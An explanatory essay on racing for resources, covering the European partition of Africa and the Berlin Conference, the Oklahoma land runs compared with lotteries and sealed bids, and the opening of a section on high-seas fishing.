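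Bismarck's remarks suggest that Africa was a side issue for him. He is said to have told a German explorer in 1888 that his map of Africa lay in Europe, with Russia on one side, France on the other and Germany in the middle. A senior official recorded him as calling the colonial business a sham that the government needed for the elections of 1884. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought Bismarck wanted a quarrel with Britain in order to get closer to France. His motive differs between these accounts, but in all of them he gains from making the claim, whatever the land might produce.

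Other historians point to ambitious individuals acting largely outside their governments' control. Carl Peters went to East Africa in 1884 without official backing, collected a dozen treaties in a few weeks and had an imperial charter by the following February. Sir George Goldie bought out his French competitors on the lower Niger in 1884, which gave Britain a commercial claim there. He also used quarrels between African rulers to extend his company's influence. French officers on the upper Niger repeatedly advanced further than Paris had authorised.

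Such men produced claims faster than governments would have alone, but ministers still decided which ones to keep. The Makoko treaty was of little use to France until the Chamber wanted it. In February 1890 Peters signed a treaty with Mwanga, the king of Buganda in what is now Uganda, and his government gave up its claim to the country four months later.

### Fear of a rival

Ministers and officials often said openly that they were claiming land to keep rivals from taking it. In June 1883 Percy Anderson, who handled African affairs at the Foreign Office, wrote that British protectorates on the coast near the Niger would be unwelcome burdens but French ones would be fatal, and that one or the other was bound to come. Jules Ferry, French prime minister until a few months earlier, told the Chamber in July 1885 that a nation that stood aside while its rivals expanded was on the road to decline.

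Britain usually waited where it saw no rival. The older history *Europe and Africa* describes how Britain declined to step in when fighting in South-West Africa endangered German missionaries around 1880. The Foreign Office said its responsibility ended at Walvis Bay and the small area around it. In February 1883 Count Herbert Bismarck, the chancellor's son, raised the matter again in London. That November Britain conceded that it ruled only a few points on the coast but warned that another power's claim to the rest would infringe its rights. It wanted to keep others out without governing the territory. The German government asked what title Britain had, waited months for an answer and declared a protectorate in April 1884.

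According to *Europe and Africa*, Britain was in no hurry to claim territory in West Africa until French and German activity pushed it into a definite policy. In 1884 the British consul, Edward Hewett, was sailing along the coast to collect treaties, but Gustav Nachtigal raised the German flag in Cameroon on 14 July, five days before Hewett arrived.

The fears were not always well founded. *Togoland treaty*, a King's Collections page about the official German papers on Nachtigal's mission, traces the mission back to an 1882 convention between Britain and France. The German government apparently worried that the two had agreed on spheres of interest that would put German traders at a disadvantage. *Europe and Africa* records that Britain and France agreed on the northern boundary of Sierra Leone that year. If this was the convention that worried Berlin, the fear had little basis. Historians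 call the German mood of the time *Torschlusspanik*, the panic of people who think the gate is about to shut.

The threat to the Nile in Holmwood's letter was also smaller than it sounded, although in 1893 a French engineer did suggest damming the river near Fashoda. Most of the water that reaches Egypt each year comes from the Ethiopian highlands, largely through tributaries that join the Nile below Fashoda. The worry had some basis, since the White Nile supplies most of the river's water in spring and early summer, when Egypt's cotton needed it. But in the 1890s a builder would have had to bring the materials for a dam across the continent, and Marchand found it hard to bring 132 soldiers.

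In April 1884 Leopold promised France first refusal if his association ever had to sell its territory on the Congo. The French expected him to run out of money, so they were happy to let him carry on. He also meant the promise to alarm Britain and Germany, which were suspicious of France. They now had a reason to want him to succeed, because his bankruptcy might give France the whole basin.

Not everybody accepted this reasoning. In September 1883 a writer in The Spectator reported "a certain dismay" at the many letters and articles calling for a British or an international protectorate over the Congo, all of which mentioned that the French and Portuguese were settling there. The writer asked whether Britain could not, for once, leave both schemes alone.

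### What African rulers did

Every treaty needed an African ruler's mark, and the rulers had their own reasons for signing. The Makoko probably hoped that a French post would bring trade to his side of the pool and strengthen him against neighbouring chiefs. On the Cameroon coast, the Duala kings had been asking Britain for protection since 1879. Britain took so long to respond that they signed with German merchants in July 1884, after obtaining a written assurance, which the Germans later ignored, that white traders would not bypass them by going inland. Jaja, ruler of the palm-oil port of Opobo, had the free-trade clause struck out before he signed with Britain in 1884, but three years later a British consul deported him for controlling the trade that the clause would have opened.

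African rulers also set Europeans against one another. Mwanga signed a treaty with Peters in February 1890 and another with Lugard, who represented the British company, in December. Samori Touré, who had built an empire around the upper Niger, fought the French from 1882, made treaties with them in 1886 and 1887, and offered to put his country under British protection. Britain declined, but he was able to buy modern rifles through Sierra Leone. French troops did not capture him until 1898.

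Menelik II of Ethiopia fared best of the African rulers. In 1889 he signed a treaty with Italy in Amharic and Italian. The Amharic text allowed him to use Italy as his go-between with other powers, but the Italian text required him to, and Italy presented this as a protectorate. Menelik rejected that reading and bought arms from several countries. In 1891 he wrote to the European governments that he would not look on while distant powers divided Africa, and, like them, he claimed territory, setting borders as far out as Khartoum and Lake Victoria. His army destroyed an Italian invasion force at Adwa in March 1896, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

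Resistance slowed the occupation of land much more than the claiming of it, since a European minister could accept a boundary across Samori's empire without defeating him. Treaties sped up the partition because a government could show them to its rivals as evidence of a claim. A ruler who signed with one power to hold off another therefore gave both more reason to hurry.

### The start and the pace

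Fear of rivals explains the pace of the partition better than its start. Once the scramble was under way, claims followed one another in days or weeks, as Consul Hewett found in Cameroon, where he needed to reach a river mouth by the second week of July. Commodity prices and medicine changed over years, too slowly to explain such short deadlines.

Governments did not slow their claims when the terms of trade began to fall after 1885, which also suggests that rising prices were not driving the partition. This evidence is weak, because nobody in 1888 could know that the fall would last for half a century, and the quantity of exports was still growing.

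The French move of 1879 is harder to attribute to a single cause, because several motives for an early claim were present in the same few years. No rival was then seriously advancing on the upper Niger, though French officials worried that Britain might. They also had a growing trade, plans for a railway and a belief that the region held gold. Frankema and colleagues ask whether France would have gone ahead if West Africa had mattered as little to its trade as it did to Britain's, or if prices had not risen for fifty years, and they accept that no formal test can answer either question.

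Ministers' statements do not settle whether hope of trade or fear of a rival drove the partition, and neither do the speeches on Uganda. The two motives are easiest to tell apart in places with almost nothing to trade, such as the upper Nile, where fear of a rival was enough to bring Britain and France close to war.

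## Did the Berlin Conference restrain the scramble or speed it up?

The powers tried to bring some order to their claims well before Fashoda. Bismarck hosted representatives of fourteen states in Berlin from 15 November 1884 to 26 February 1885: twelve European states, the United States and the Ottoman Empire. No African state took part. *Between law and history* (Craven, 2015) notes that the main European powers did not invite Zanzibar, although they acknowledged its full sovereignty at the time.

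Bismarck and Ferry had worked out the agenda between April and October 1884. Both wanted to check Britain, which had agreed to recognise Portugal's claim to the mouth of the Congo. Portugal could then have shut other countries' traders out of the interior. The agenda covered free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and the Niger, and the formalities for new claims on the African coasts.

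### The General Act

The delegates' treaty, the General Act, has 38 articles and mostly concerns trade. "The World and Japan" Database reproduces the English text as *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*. Merchants of every nation could do business throughout the Congo basin and in a wide belt running east to the Indian Ocean. Governments there could not grant monopolies or charge import duties, though the powers could reconsider the ban on duties after twenty years. Merchant ships of all nations could use the Congo and the Niger, even in wartime. An international commission was to run navigation on the Congo, but the powers never set it up.

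The signatories also promised to watch over "the preservation of the native tribes", to help suppress the slave trade and to seek mediation before fighting over anything in the free-trade zone.

Only two articles of the conference's General Act deal with claiming land. Article 34 required a power that took new land on the African coast, or set up a protectorate there, to notify the other signatories, "to enable them, if need be, to make good any claims of their own". In Article 35 the powers accepted a duty to establish enough authority in the coastal regions they occupied to protect existing rights and, where it applied, free trade.

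Lawyers trace the rule of effective occupation to these articles. Under this rule, a claim to territory counts only if the claimant exercises real authority there. But the articles demand much less. They cover only new claims on the coast. They set no deadline for establishing authority, and a government that never established any would not lose its claim. Britain also persuaded the others to leave protectorates out of Article 35, so a government that called its claim a protectorate had only to send the notice.

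The Act had no rule for claims inland, where most of the continent lay. Governments often relied on the hinterland doctrine, the idea that whoever holds a stretch of coast has a right to the land behind it. The appendix to *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, a study of how Africa's borders formed, records that Salisbury rejected the idea. French diplomats objected in 1898 that the coast was curved, so every inland point lay behind several stretches of it.

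The delegates also avoided the question of what gave a European government any right to African land. John Kasson, an American delegate, wanted each claimant to obtain the voluntary consent of the people living there, unless they had provoked the aggression, but the Act contains no such condition. African rulers could sign away sovereignty in a treaty only if they had it, but if they had it, their land was not free for others to occupy. Lawyers argued over this contradiction for years, and governments went on claiming both that African rulers had sovereignty and that they had none.

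### The myth of the map

Governments had already settled many of Africa's boundaries before the delegates met in Berlin, as Katzenellenbogen pointed out in a 1996 essay, "It Didn't Happen at Berlin". Historians have tried for decades to correct the popular belief that the delegates divided the continent among themselves. Hargreaves, in *The Berlin West Africa Conference*, describes the quarrel that broke out when a German professor proposed to mark the centenary. Africans who believed that the conference had launched the partition suspected him of wanting to celebrate it.

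They settled most of the others afterwards. In *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet (2024) traced the history of all 107 borders between African colonies as they stood around 1960. They found that half of these borders first took form in 1891 or later, and half reached their final form in 1908 or later. They also measured how much of the interior (land more than 300 kilometres from the sea) Europeans had claimed at three dates.

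| Year | Interior claimed | Borders with a first version | Borders in final form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 22% | 31% | 7% |
| 1895 | 58% | 55% | 25% |
| 1902 | 90% | 70% | 36% |

The Congo was the exception. The United States had recognised Leopold's association, a private body with a collection of treaties, in April 1884, and Germany did so a week before the conference opened. While the conference sat, other governments followed, and the association signed agreements with France and Portugal that fixed its frontiers near the mouth of the river. By the end the association could sign the Act itself, and in July 1885 it became the Congo Free State, with Leopold as its sovereign. Even in the Congo, the powers later redrew most of the frontiers, replacing many of the straight lines with rivers and lakes.

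Paine and colleagues also tested the belief that Europeans drew the borders without regard to local conditions. They divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each roughly 55 kilometres across, and mapped 46 African states that existed before colonisation. Other things being equal, a square on the edge of one of these states had a 23.8 per cent chance of containing a modern border, against 14.2 per cent for other squares. A square wholly inside a state had a 6.6 per cent chance. The presence of one of Africa's ten longest rivers in a square raised the chance from 14.2 to 31.3 per cent.

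They then read treaties and diplomatic histories for each border and judged that an older political frontier had directly affected 66 of the 107. This count rests on their own judgement, but they published more than a hundred pages of notes so that others can check it. Rivers, lakes or watersheds form the main part of 63 per cent of the borders. Straight lines are the main feature of 37 per cent, mostly in deserts.

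Europeans had a selfish reason to learn where African states ended. They had come to accept that a treaty with a ruler gave a claim to all the land under him, a principle that diplomats called suzerainty. A government with such a treaty wanted the ruler's domain to be as large as possible, and its rivals wanted it to be small, so both sent people to find out how far it extended. In effect, the powers had adopted their own rule for inland claims, where the conference had set none.

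### Restraint or race

On one reading, the conference made the scramble safer for Europeans. Requiring notice of a claim gave rivals time to object before anyone had soldiers there. France, Portugal and Leopold had been competing for the Congo, and it went to Leopold, the weakest of them, on terms the others could accept. No two colonial powers of western Europe went to war over an African boundary before 1914.

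But the Act did little to prevent war between the European powers. Britain and France came closest to war at Fashoda and at Bussa on the Niger. Both places were far inland, where the duty to notify did not apply, and outside the zone in which the signatories had promised to try mediation. Governments seem to have avoided war mainly because they thought African land was not worth fighting each other for.

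Craven argues instead that the conference sped up the scramble, because the prospect of it encouraged governments to extend their claims beforehand to strengthen their bargaining position. Hewett's voyage and Germany's protectorates in Togo and Cameroon fit this argument, since they came while Bismarck and Ferry were discussing the idea of a conference. But Craven also cites France's approval of the Makoko treaty in 1882, before those discussions had begun.

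Evidence from the first ten years points against another charge, made by a writer for African Arguments, that effective occupation "militarised the process" because claimants now had to put troops on the ground. According to Paine and colleagues, British agents signed an average of 0.9 treaties a year with African rulers between 1808 and 1883, and 59 a year between 1884 and 1893. Governments accepted these treaties whether or not the claimant governed the territory. France signed a treaty with the state of Futa Jalon in 1881, and Portugal recognised France's claim, but French troops did not defeat Futa Jalon until 1896.

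The surge in treaties doesn't prove that the conference caused it either. The race was already under way by 1884, and decade averages can't separate the effect of the Act from the effects of everything else governments were doing.

### Nikki and Bussa

Troops became involved when two governments held treaties for the same land, as in Borgu, a country west of the lower Niger. Goldie's firm, by then called the Royal Niger Company, had a treaty with the king of Bussa, on the river, and claimed he was overlord of all of Borgu. The French replied that the overlord was the king of Nikki, farther west. Under the principle of suzerainty, a treaty with Nikki might settle the claim to Borgu. Lugard, now working for the company, signed a treaty there in November 1894, and a French officer, Captain Decoeur, signed another later that month.

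Each side had a treaty, so the French turned to occupation. By early 1898 their soldiers held Bussa, where the navigable part of the Niger ends. Britain raised a new force under Lugard and put garrisons in villages close to the French posts. The two governments came close to war, but in June 1898 they signed a convention that left Bussa to Britain and Nikki to France. The new border cut Borgu in two, running roughly between the places each side most wanted.

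The outcome was different in Sokoto, a large Muslim state to the north-east, where the company had a treaty with the ruler from 1885 and France had none. In 1890 France accepted that Britain should have everything that "fairly belongs to the Kingdom of Sokoto", and the two governments drew a straight line from the Niger to Lake Chad because they knew too little to draw a better one. As French officials learned more, they argued that Maradi and Zinder, in the north, had never been subject to Sokoto. A treaty of 1904 gave both to France and put part of the boundary 15 kilometres south of Maradi. Britain had conquered Sokoto only in 1903, so its paper claim had held for eighteen years before the conquest.

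In both cases, agents raced for whatever their governments accepted as a claim. When a ruler's mark on a treaty was enough, they collected marks. When an overlord's mark outranked a vassal's, they raced to Nikki to get the overlord's. When two marks cancelled each other out, governments sent soldiers. A treaty was cheap, like the £1 stake in the earlier example. Garrisons cost far more, so governments used them only where a treaty claim was in danger.

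Changing the rules for territorial claims also moves land from one kind of owner to another. *Seeing the Berlin Conference from the Periphery* describes Latin American diplomats' fear that new criteria for colonial claims would endanger their own countries' sovereignty over vast, remote territories. Their governments owned much land that they did not occupy, and under a strict occupation rule they would have had to hurry to occupy it, though nobody had moved against them.

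### The Congo Free State

The people of the Congo suffered most from what the conference did settle. Leopold's state had to police the territory, fight the slave trade and provide transport past the rapids, but it could not charge import duties. It survived on a lottery and on Belgian loans of 25 million francs in 1890 and 7 million in 1895. A second conference, in Brussels, allowed it to charge an import duty of 10 per cent.

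In 1891 Leopold's Congo Free State declared all "vacant" land its own, along with the ivory and rubber on it. A trader who bought rubber from villagers could now be charged with handling stolen goods. In place of taxes, the state required people to work for it as porters, paddlers and rubber gatherers. It also leased huge areas to companies that did the same. Soldiers and company guards took hostages, burned villages and killed people who brought in too little. Roger Casement, a British consul, reported on the abuses in 1904. Leopold's own commission of inquiry followed, and Belgium took over the Congo in 1908.

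Craven argues that the Berlin Act's free-trade rules were partly responsible for the monopoly in the Congo that the Act had forbidden. The powers had meant to keep the Congo open to everyone by making it unprofitable to own, but trade needed a railway and a police force, which only a government could provide. Because that government could not raise money from duties, it took money from the inhabitants instead, which created the monopoly.

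This explains why the state was short of money in 1890 better than it explains what happened next. The rubber decree followed the relaxation of the duty rule, and by about 1900 rubber brought in more than the state needed. Leopold spent part of the surplus on buildings in Belgium. Craven does not think Leopold's greed alone explains what happened, but the rules could hardly have had this result without it.

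Nobody knows how many people died. Estimates of the loss of population run from about one million to ten million or more. The best-known figure, about ten million, comes from Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998). It combines a Belgian commission's 1919 opinion that the population had halved with a 1924 census that put it at about ten million. The figure depends heavily on the commission's opinion, which can't be checked against a census because none existed for the 1880s. If the population had fallen by a quarter to reach ten million, the loss would be 3.3 million, and if by a tenth, 1.1 million.

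These figures also include people who died of sleeping sickness and smallpox, people who fled across a border, and children whom couples never had because of hunger or separation. Forced labour increased all of these losses, but by how much is unclear. Some of the decline also came after 1908. Witnesses described the killing in detail at the time, so the weakness of the figures is no reason to doubt that it happened.

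### Divided peoples

Borders drawn during the scramble may still be causing harm. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2016), in *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, compared the homelands of peoples divided by a modern border with those of undivided peoples. They laid present-day borders over the anthropologist George Murdock's map of where peoples lived before colonisation. According to the American Economic Association's summary, 28 per cent of 825 groups were divided. The Maasai, for example, live in both Kenya and Tanzania, and the border between Togo and Ghana divides the Ewe.

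*The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa* then matched the map to records of recent violence and found that it was more frequent, deadlier and longer-lasting in the divided homelands. A 2013 draft used more than 43,000 conflict events from 1997 to 2010 and, on its most conservative estimates, put the intensity of civil conflict about 30 per cent higher there. The published study also found that neighbouring countries often sent troops into these areas and that governments often discriminated against the divided peoples.

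The comparison works only if chance largely determined which peoples the borders divided. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou defend this by showing that divided and undivided peoples were alike in many respects, apart from the size of their land and the presence of lakes and rivers. Paine and colleagues doubt that chance played so large a part. Europeans seldom drew borders through states with a recognised ruler, so the peoples they divided more often had no central government. That difference could affect how much fighting there is today, and they argue that Murdock's map is a poor tool for detecting it. They do not claim that the finding about violence is wrong.

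They also think that better-informed diplomats would have done little to prevent the harm. Peoples without fixed frontiers lived among one another and moved often, so any permanent line would have divided some of them. The colonies were also far larger than most of the states they replaced and forced peoples with no shared political history under one government. Avoiding that would have required hundreds of separate countries.

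## What did racing for land cost in the Oklahoma runs?

The United States government controlled the land in Oklahoma, whereas no authority stood above the governments competing for Africa. It opened the land to settlers in five races, called runs, between 1889 and 1895, and chose the day of each. It then allocated similar land nearby by lottery in 1901 and by sealed bids in 1906, so economists can compare the cost of racing with that of other methods.

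### How the land came to be open

Under the Indian Removal Act of 1830, the federal government pushed the Cherokee, Creek, Seminole and other nations out of the Southeast. Many people died on the way to Indian Territory, now most of Oklahoma, where other nations already lived. The Legal Genealogist's *When the Boomers met the Sooners* quotes the promise to the removed nations that the land was theirs "as long as grass grows or water runs".

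Some of the nations sided with the Confederacy in the Civil War, and in 1866 the government imposed new treaties that took much of their land. The Creek and Seminole had to give up a large tract in the middle of the territory, where the government planned to settle other nations. It never assigned about 2 million acres of this tract, which became known as the Unassigned Lands.

Settlers came anyway. Maguire and Wiederholt (2018) report in *1889 Oklahoma Land Run* that the white population of Indian Territory grew from 6,000 in 1880 to 36,500 in 1886. Some had married into the nations, rented farmland or worked on the railways, while others grazed cattle without paying. A movement of "boomers" demanded that Congress open the land to settlement. Their best-known leader, David Payne, repeatedly took parties in, and the army usually threw them out. Railway companies wanted farmers along their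 lines, and according to *Order and Disorder* (1993), the Frisco Railway bought 5,000 shares in Payne's colony. After three failed attempts to settle the Unassigned Lands, Payne turned to the Cherokee Outlet, a strip along the Kansas border that belonged to the Cherokee. By June 1884 more than 1,500 settlers had gathered there.

The boomers gained no title by trespassing, but they made it harder for the government to keep the land closed. In early 1889 the Creek sold their remaining rights for about $2.3 million, and the Seminole sold theirs for about $1.9 million. Congress then authorised the opening, and on 23 March President Benjamin Harrison set it for noon on 22 April, which gave settlers a month to gather.

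Most of the later openings followed from allotment. The General Allotment Act of 1887 let the government divide a reservation into individual farms, assign one to each member of the nation and declare the rest "surplus". *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024) estimates that reservations across the country lost 90 to 100 million acres this way, two-thirds of the land the nations held.

The government's agreements with the nations could be fraudulent. The Kiowa refused to bargain with federal negotiators known as the Jerome Commission, so the commissioners dictated an agreement to their own secretary. In Washington they substituted an altered copy with forged signatures. Even with the forgeries, it was 21 to 91 signatures short of the required number, but Congress ratified it in 1900.

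| Opening | Whose land | Acres, roughly | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1889 | Unassigned Lands (Creek and Seminole) | 2 million | Run |
| September 1891 | Iowa, Sac and Fox, Potawatomi, Shawnee | 900,000 | Run |
| April 1892 | Cheyenne and Arapaho | 3.5 million | Run |
| September 1893 | Cherokee Outlet | more than 6 million | Run |
| May 1895 | Kickapoo | 183,000 | Run |
| August 1901 | Wichita, Caddo, Kiowa, Comanche, Apache | 2.1 million | Lottery |
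| December 1906 | "Big Pasture" (Kiowa, Comanche, Apache) | 500,000 | Sealed bids |

### From the starting line to a deed

Before the first run, soldiers removed trespassers and helped surveyors divide the land into 160-acre squares with a stone at each corner. Settlers lined up along the boundary, and a gunshot started the race at noon on 22 April. Most people rode or drove wagons, and others took the Santa Fe Railway, which ran through the middle of the tract.

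A settler who reached an empty square drove in a flag or stake, then travelled to the land office at Guthrie or Kingfisher to register the claim. Armed men sometimes took a plot from the person who had reached it first. Under the ordinary homestead law, a settler who then paid small fees, lived on the land for five years and improved it received the deed. Homesteaders could also buy the deed early, as more than a fifth did nationwide between 1881 and 1904.

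Staking a claim in the run cost almost nothing, so people competed to reach the land first. The winner then had to work the plot, which was expensive, and start living on it at once, so nobody could claim land in 1889 and leave it empty until farming became profitable.

In 1893 the government tried to bring order to the Cherokee Outlet run by making everyone register in advance. It set up nine booths on the open prairie, where thousands of people queued in the September heat. One woman got past the line by saying she was bringing the chief clerk his coffee, then persuaded a clerk to register her. The Public Lands Foundation's *Oklahoma Land Rush* (2023) describes overwhelmed officials, bribery, fraud and prairie fires. Claimants in the Outlet also had to pay between $1.00 and $2.50 an acre. According to the Foundation, only about a quarter of filers ever received a deed.

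### The Sooners

Anyone who entered the Unassigned Lands before noon on 22 April permanently lost the right to claim land there. Many people entered early anyway, and settlers called them "Sooners". William Willard Howard, who reported the run for Harper's Weekly, described people hiding in the woods before the start. Joy recounts in *The Rush to Oklahoma* that Howard thought nine-tenths of them went on to settle illegally and expected a great deal of litigation.

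The starting gun was supposed to stop contenders from arriving ever earlier to beat one another, as they do in the racing model. This could work only if officials caught the people who entered before it fired. A Sooner who hid well and came out at noon on a tired-looking horse was hard to tell from an honest rider.

Some of the early entrants, such as railway workers and federal officials, had permission to be inside the territory. Alexander Smith, who worked on the Santa Fe line, was living beside the track when the land opened. At noon he walked off the railway's land and claimed the plot next to it. Although he had been there legally, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Smith v. Townsend* (1893) because he had an advantage over the people waiting at the border.

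Nobody knows how many Sooners there were. *Order and Disorder* reports them in every run but says the common claim that they were half of the successful claimants in 1889 is probably exaggerated. Rivals had a reason to exaggerate, because a settler who arrived second could win the plot by proving that the first had come too soon. By 1892 about 5,000 claims were in dispute, compared with some 11,000 farm claims made on the first day.

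These disputes should be counted among the losses from the run. Both sides had to pay lawyers and bring witnesses to the land office, and a settler who might lose his plot had little reason to build a good house on it. Alston and colleagues found a similar delay on other frontiers, where the government was slow to enforce rights it had already defined. In Oklahoma, however, most claimants contested their claims at the land office and in the courts.

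### How many people raced

About 50,000 people joined the first run, according to the usual estimate, which Maguire and Wiederholt repeat. The land had room for about 12,000 farms, so if everyone had wanted one, about three out of four would have gone without.

The 1890 census suggests that far fewer than 50,000 people raced for farms. It counted 54,234 people in the Unassigned Lands a year after the run. In Payne County, one of the counties formed there, 6,872 people lived in 1,782 households, or just under four per household. At that rate the whole population made up about 14,000 households, many of them in towns. Some disappointed racers had certainly gone home by then, but the number racing for a farm could have been near 50,000 only if tens of thousands had left.

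Digitised federal land grants, checked against the censuses, indicate that traditional accounts greatly overstate how many people raced for farmland in each of the six openings from 1889 to 1901. The clearest case is the Cheyenne and Arapaho run of 1892, which is commonly said to have drawn 25,000 people. Participants claimed only about 700,000 of the 3.5 million acres, or about 4,400 farms.

Reporters probably formed their impressions in the towns. Guthrie and Oklahoma City had 10,000 or more settlers by sunset on the first day, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Newspaper stories that named a place nearly always named one of these two, and 38 companies tried to lay out a town at Guthrie on the opening day. A town lot was much smaller than a farm and worth far more per acre, so seeing the crowd at a station taught reporters little about the prairie twenty miles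 away. Legends also grew, such as the false story that made Nannita Daisey famous, in which she leapt from a moving train to stake her 1889 homestead.

The land grants are also an incomplete record, because the government issued them only to people who finished the process. To date a claim, researchers have to assume that the homesteader arrived five years before the deed. Daisey received hers in June 1895, six years after her claim, so this method would date her arrival a year late. That error is minor, but the records also leave out anyone who gave up before getting a deed, such as a settler who raced in 1889 and left the plot to someone else in 1891. There may have been many such settlers if the Public Lands Foundation is right that three-quarters of filers never got a deed. The population census does not have this gap, and it also suggests that the 1889 race was smaller than the legend.

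### Estimates of the waste

In the racing model, contenders destroy rent by claiming land too early. The government fixed the date of the Oklahoma openings, so contenders competed on speed instead. If a plot is worth $500 to whoever reaches it first, riders will pay for faster horses, scouting trips and weeks in camp near the starting line, as long as each extra dollar adds at least a dollar to their expected winnings. After these expenses, the winner may gain little from a free farm, and the losers have spent their money for nothing.

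Allen and Leonard (2020), in *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, tested this account on the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims from the five runs and the lottery. The data supported their model's predictions that people hurry more when the land is better and when hurrying is cheaper. They conclude that investment in speed used up potential rent.

The finding about land quality is weak evidence of racing on its own, because the first people to arrive would have chosen the best plots even if nobody had hurried. The finding about cost is stronger evidence, because cheaper racing would not have made people faster if they had merely been choosing in order. Neither result measures what people spent, and the claims of settlers who gave up are missing here too.

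In *The Costs of Free Land*, Bohanon and Coelho (1998) modelled both runs and lotteries and compared the results with evidence from Oklahoma. They conclude that participants lost some, and possibly all, of the benefit of the free land, and that runs and lotteries imposed different real costs. This wide range leaves open whether the typical winner did well.

Racing was probably very wasteful for the best plots and town lots, but caused very little waste elsewhere. The gain from arriving first was only the difference in quality between the plot a settler claimed and the best one still free. That difference was large beside a railway station and small in the dry west of the Cheyenne and Arapaho lands, where most of the land went unclaimed in 1892.

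Land eventually ran short. HistoryNet reports that by early 1901 only 32 of the 1,163,000 acres in the Guthrie land district were still vacant.

### Homesteading as a way to hold territory

The economist Douglas Allen defends homesteading as a way for the government to hold land it could not protect well, because settlers had to live on their plots. On this view, racing was wasteful, but it filled a region quickly and cost less than using soldiers. Allen's rivals for the land were the Confederacy, Britain and the Native nations that could still fight.

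Most homesteading came too late for this argument to explain it. In the 16 western states that Allen and Leonard studied in *Late Homesteading*, settlers took up 1,271,372 homesteads, 63 per cent of them after 1895. By then no army threatened American control of the West, and officials had surveyed most of the land and could have sold it.

Allen and Leonard answer that the threat now came from the courts. The government had taken much of the land on doubtful legal grounds, and a judge might order it to return some. Once farmers lived there, a court was likely to award money instead. To test the idea, they used an 1899 compilation of land cessions to sort land into "ceded", which a nation had agreed to give up in exchange for something, and "taken", which the government had acquired by acting alone or against open opposition. They then matched both kinds to individual homesteads and cash sales.

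After 1895, a plot that passed to a private owner had a 77.9 per cent chance of going to a homesteader rather than a cash buyer. Being on taken land raised that chance by 8.4 percentage points in the preferred estimate, and by 4.5 to 10 points in the others. These estimates allow for differences such as soil, ruggedness and distance from a railway. Among homesteads, those on land taken before 1895 were 31 per cent more likely to be late ones.

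The pattern fits Allen and Leonard's explanation, but it could also arise without any plan by Congress. Cash buyers paid at least $1.25 an acre, while homesteaders spent only time and labour. Land with a doubtful title was worth less, so cash buyers would avoid it and only homesteaders would take it. Allen and Leonard rely on this effect themselves.

Their evidence of intent comes from the laws. Congress rewrote the homestead rules several times after 1890, and the government began to keep the mineral and timber rights, but it never dropped the requirement to live on the land. The government had to sell surplus land under the Allotment Act because the money was meant for the Native nations, yet buyers had to live there as homesteaders did. A 1909 law let officials choose where settlers could claim double-sized farms. On a 1912 map of Montana, 84 per cent of the land they had chosen was taken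 land. Much of the state was too dry for small farms, so officials may have been choosing by climate rather than by title.

Allen's original argument fits the Unassigned Lands poorly. No foreign power wanted them, and the Creek and Seminole had sold their rights a few weeks before the run. The threat to federal control came from American citizens, the boomers, whom the army had spent a decade removing. Opening the land did end that expense, which is the kind of saving Allen describes.

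The Kiowa case fits the later argument much better. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued to stop the opening based on the forged agreement. The government held its lottery in August 1901, while the case was still in court. By the time the Supreme Court ruled for the government in 1903, settlers had been living on the land for more than a year.

Allen's defence depends on settlers having to live on the land, and lottery winners had to do that too, so none of this justifies a race in particular. The government could have filled the Unassigned Lands with farmers in 1889 by drawing names, without requiring them to have fast horses.

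### Run, lottery and sealed bids

Secretary of the Interior Ethan Allen Hitchcock wanted to replace what he called "the old method of wild scramble", with its disorder and disputed claims. People had to register for the 1901 lottery at El Reno or Fort Sill in July, and nearly 170,000 did, according to the National Cowboy Museum. The 2,080,000 acres made 13,000 farms, about one for every thirteen entrants.

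The lottery made speed worthless, since nobody could improve their chances by spending more, but it did not limit the number of entrants, who each had to pay for the trip to register. As an invented example, suppose a farm was worth $650 to the winner and the trip cost $20. Thirteen entrants would spend $260 between them, or 40 per cent of the farm's value. Each would still gain $30 on average after paying for the trip, so more people would enter until there were about 32 for each farm. Travel costs would then use up nearly all of the farm's value.

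Sealed bids waste the least, because a losing bidder loses only the cost of preparing the bid, and the winner's payment goes to the seller instead of being spent on horses worn out in a race. The government sold the Big Pasture this way in 1906, with a minimum price of $5 an acre. Bidders could still have met in secret and agreed to keep prices down, but nobody could cheat by crossing a starting line early, and the highest bid was easier to identify than the first rider to reach a claim.

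Each method favoured different people. A run favoured people who were strong, well mounted and without dependants. In Payne County 21.6 per cent of households consisted of a man who had come alone, compared with 2.5 per cent in the rural Midwest of 1880. Single women, widows and women legally separated from their husbands could race, but married women could not, and only 24 women in the county had settled alone. The lottery gave every entrant the same odds, although people who lived far away had to pay more to enter. The auction favoured people with savings. A poor family could still gain from more than one method. The Oklahoma Historical Society's account of Black settlers describes Mattie Carroll, who found a homestead with her mother and sister in the Cheyenne and Arapaho opening and later bid successfully with her husband for former Kiowa, Comanche and Apache land.

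The method of distributing land affected the Native nations only through the price they received. In a run or a lottery, any value above the sum already agreed with the nation went to the settlers or was lost in the competition. The Cherokee, for example, received about $8.6 million for the Outlet, roughly $1.40 an acre. In 1961 a federal claims commission found this far too little and awarded them an additional sum of more than $14 million, but the settlers' successors kept the land. The 1906 sale was better for the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache because the proceeds went into a fund for them, so they gained when bidders competed.

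But the land sold in 1906 was the pasture that the three nations had kept in common when the government opened the rest of their reservation five years earlier. They had not chosen to sell it, and although the auction was efficient, it gave them no more say over the sale than the Cherokee had over the run.

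## Why were high-seas fish stocks depleted, and did coming limits speed the catch?

A settler in Oklahoma could claim a whole plot before he ploughed any of it, but the only way to claim a fish on the high seas is to catch it. A crew that leaves a young tuna to grow has no better right than anyone else to catch it next year. Because fish breed, crews who race to catch them also leave fewer to catch later.

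### Why more boats can catch fewer fish

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people call overfishing or depletion to the fact that the resources of the sea "yield no economic rent". Anyone may fish, so new boats keep arriving until no profit is left.

Suppose each boat on a fishing ground can catch 100 tonnes a year in the long run, minus one tonne for every boat working there. A tonne sells for £1,000, and a boat costs £20,000 a year to run, including normal wages. The figures are invented, but they follow a common textbook model in which a boat's catch is proportional to the stock.

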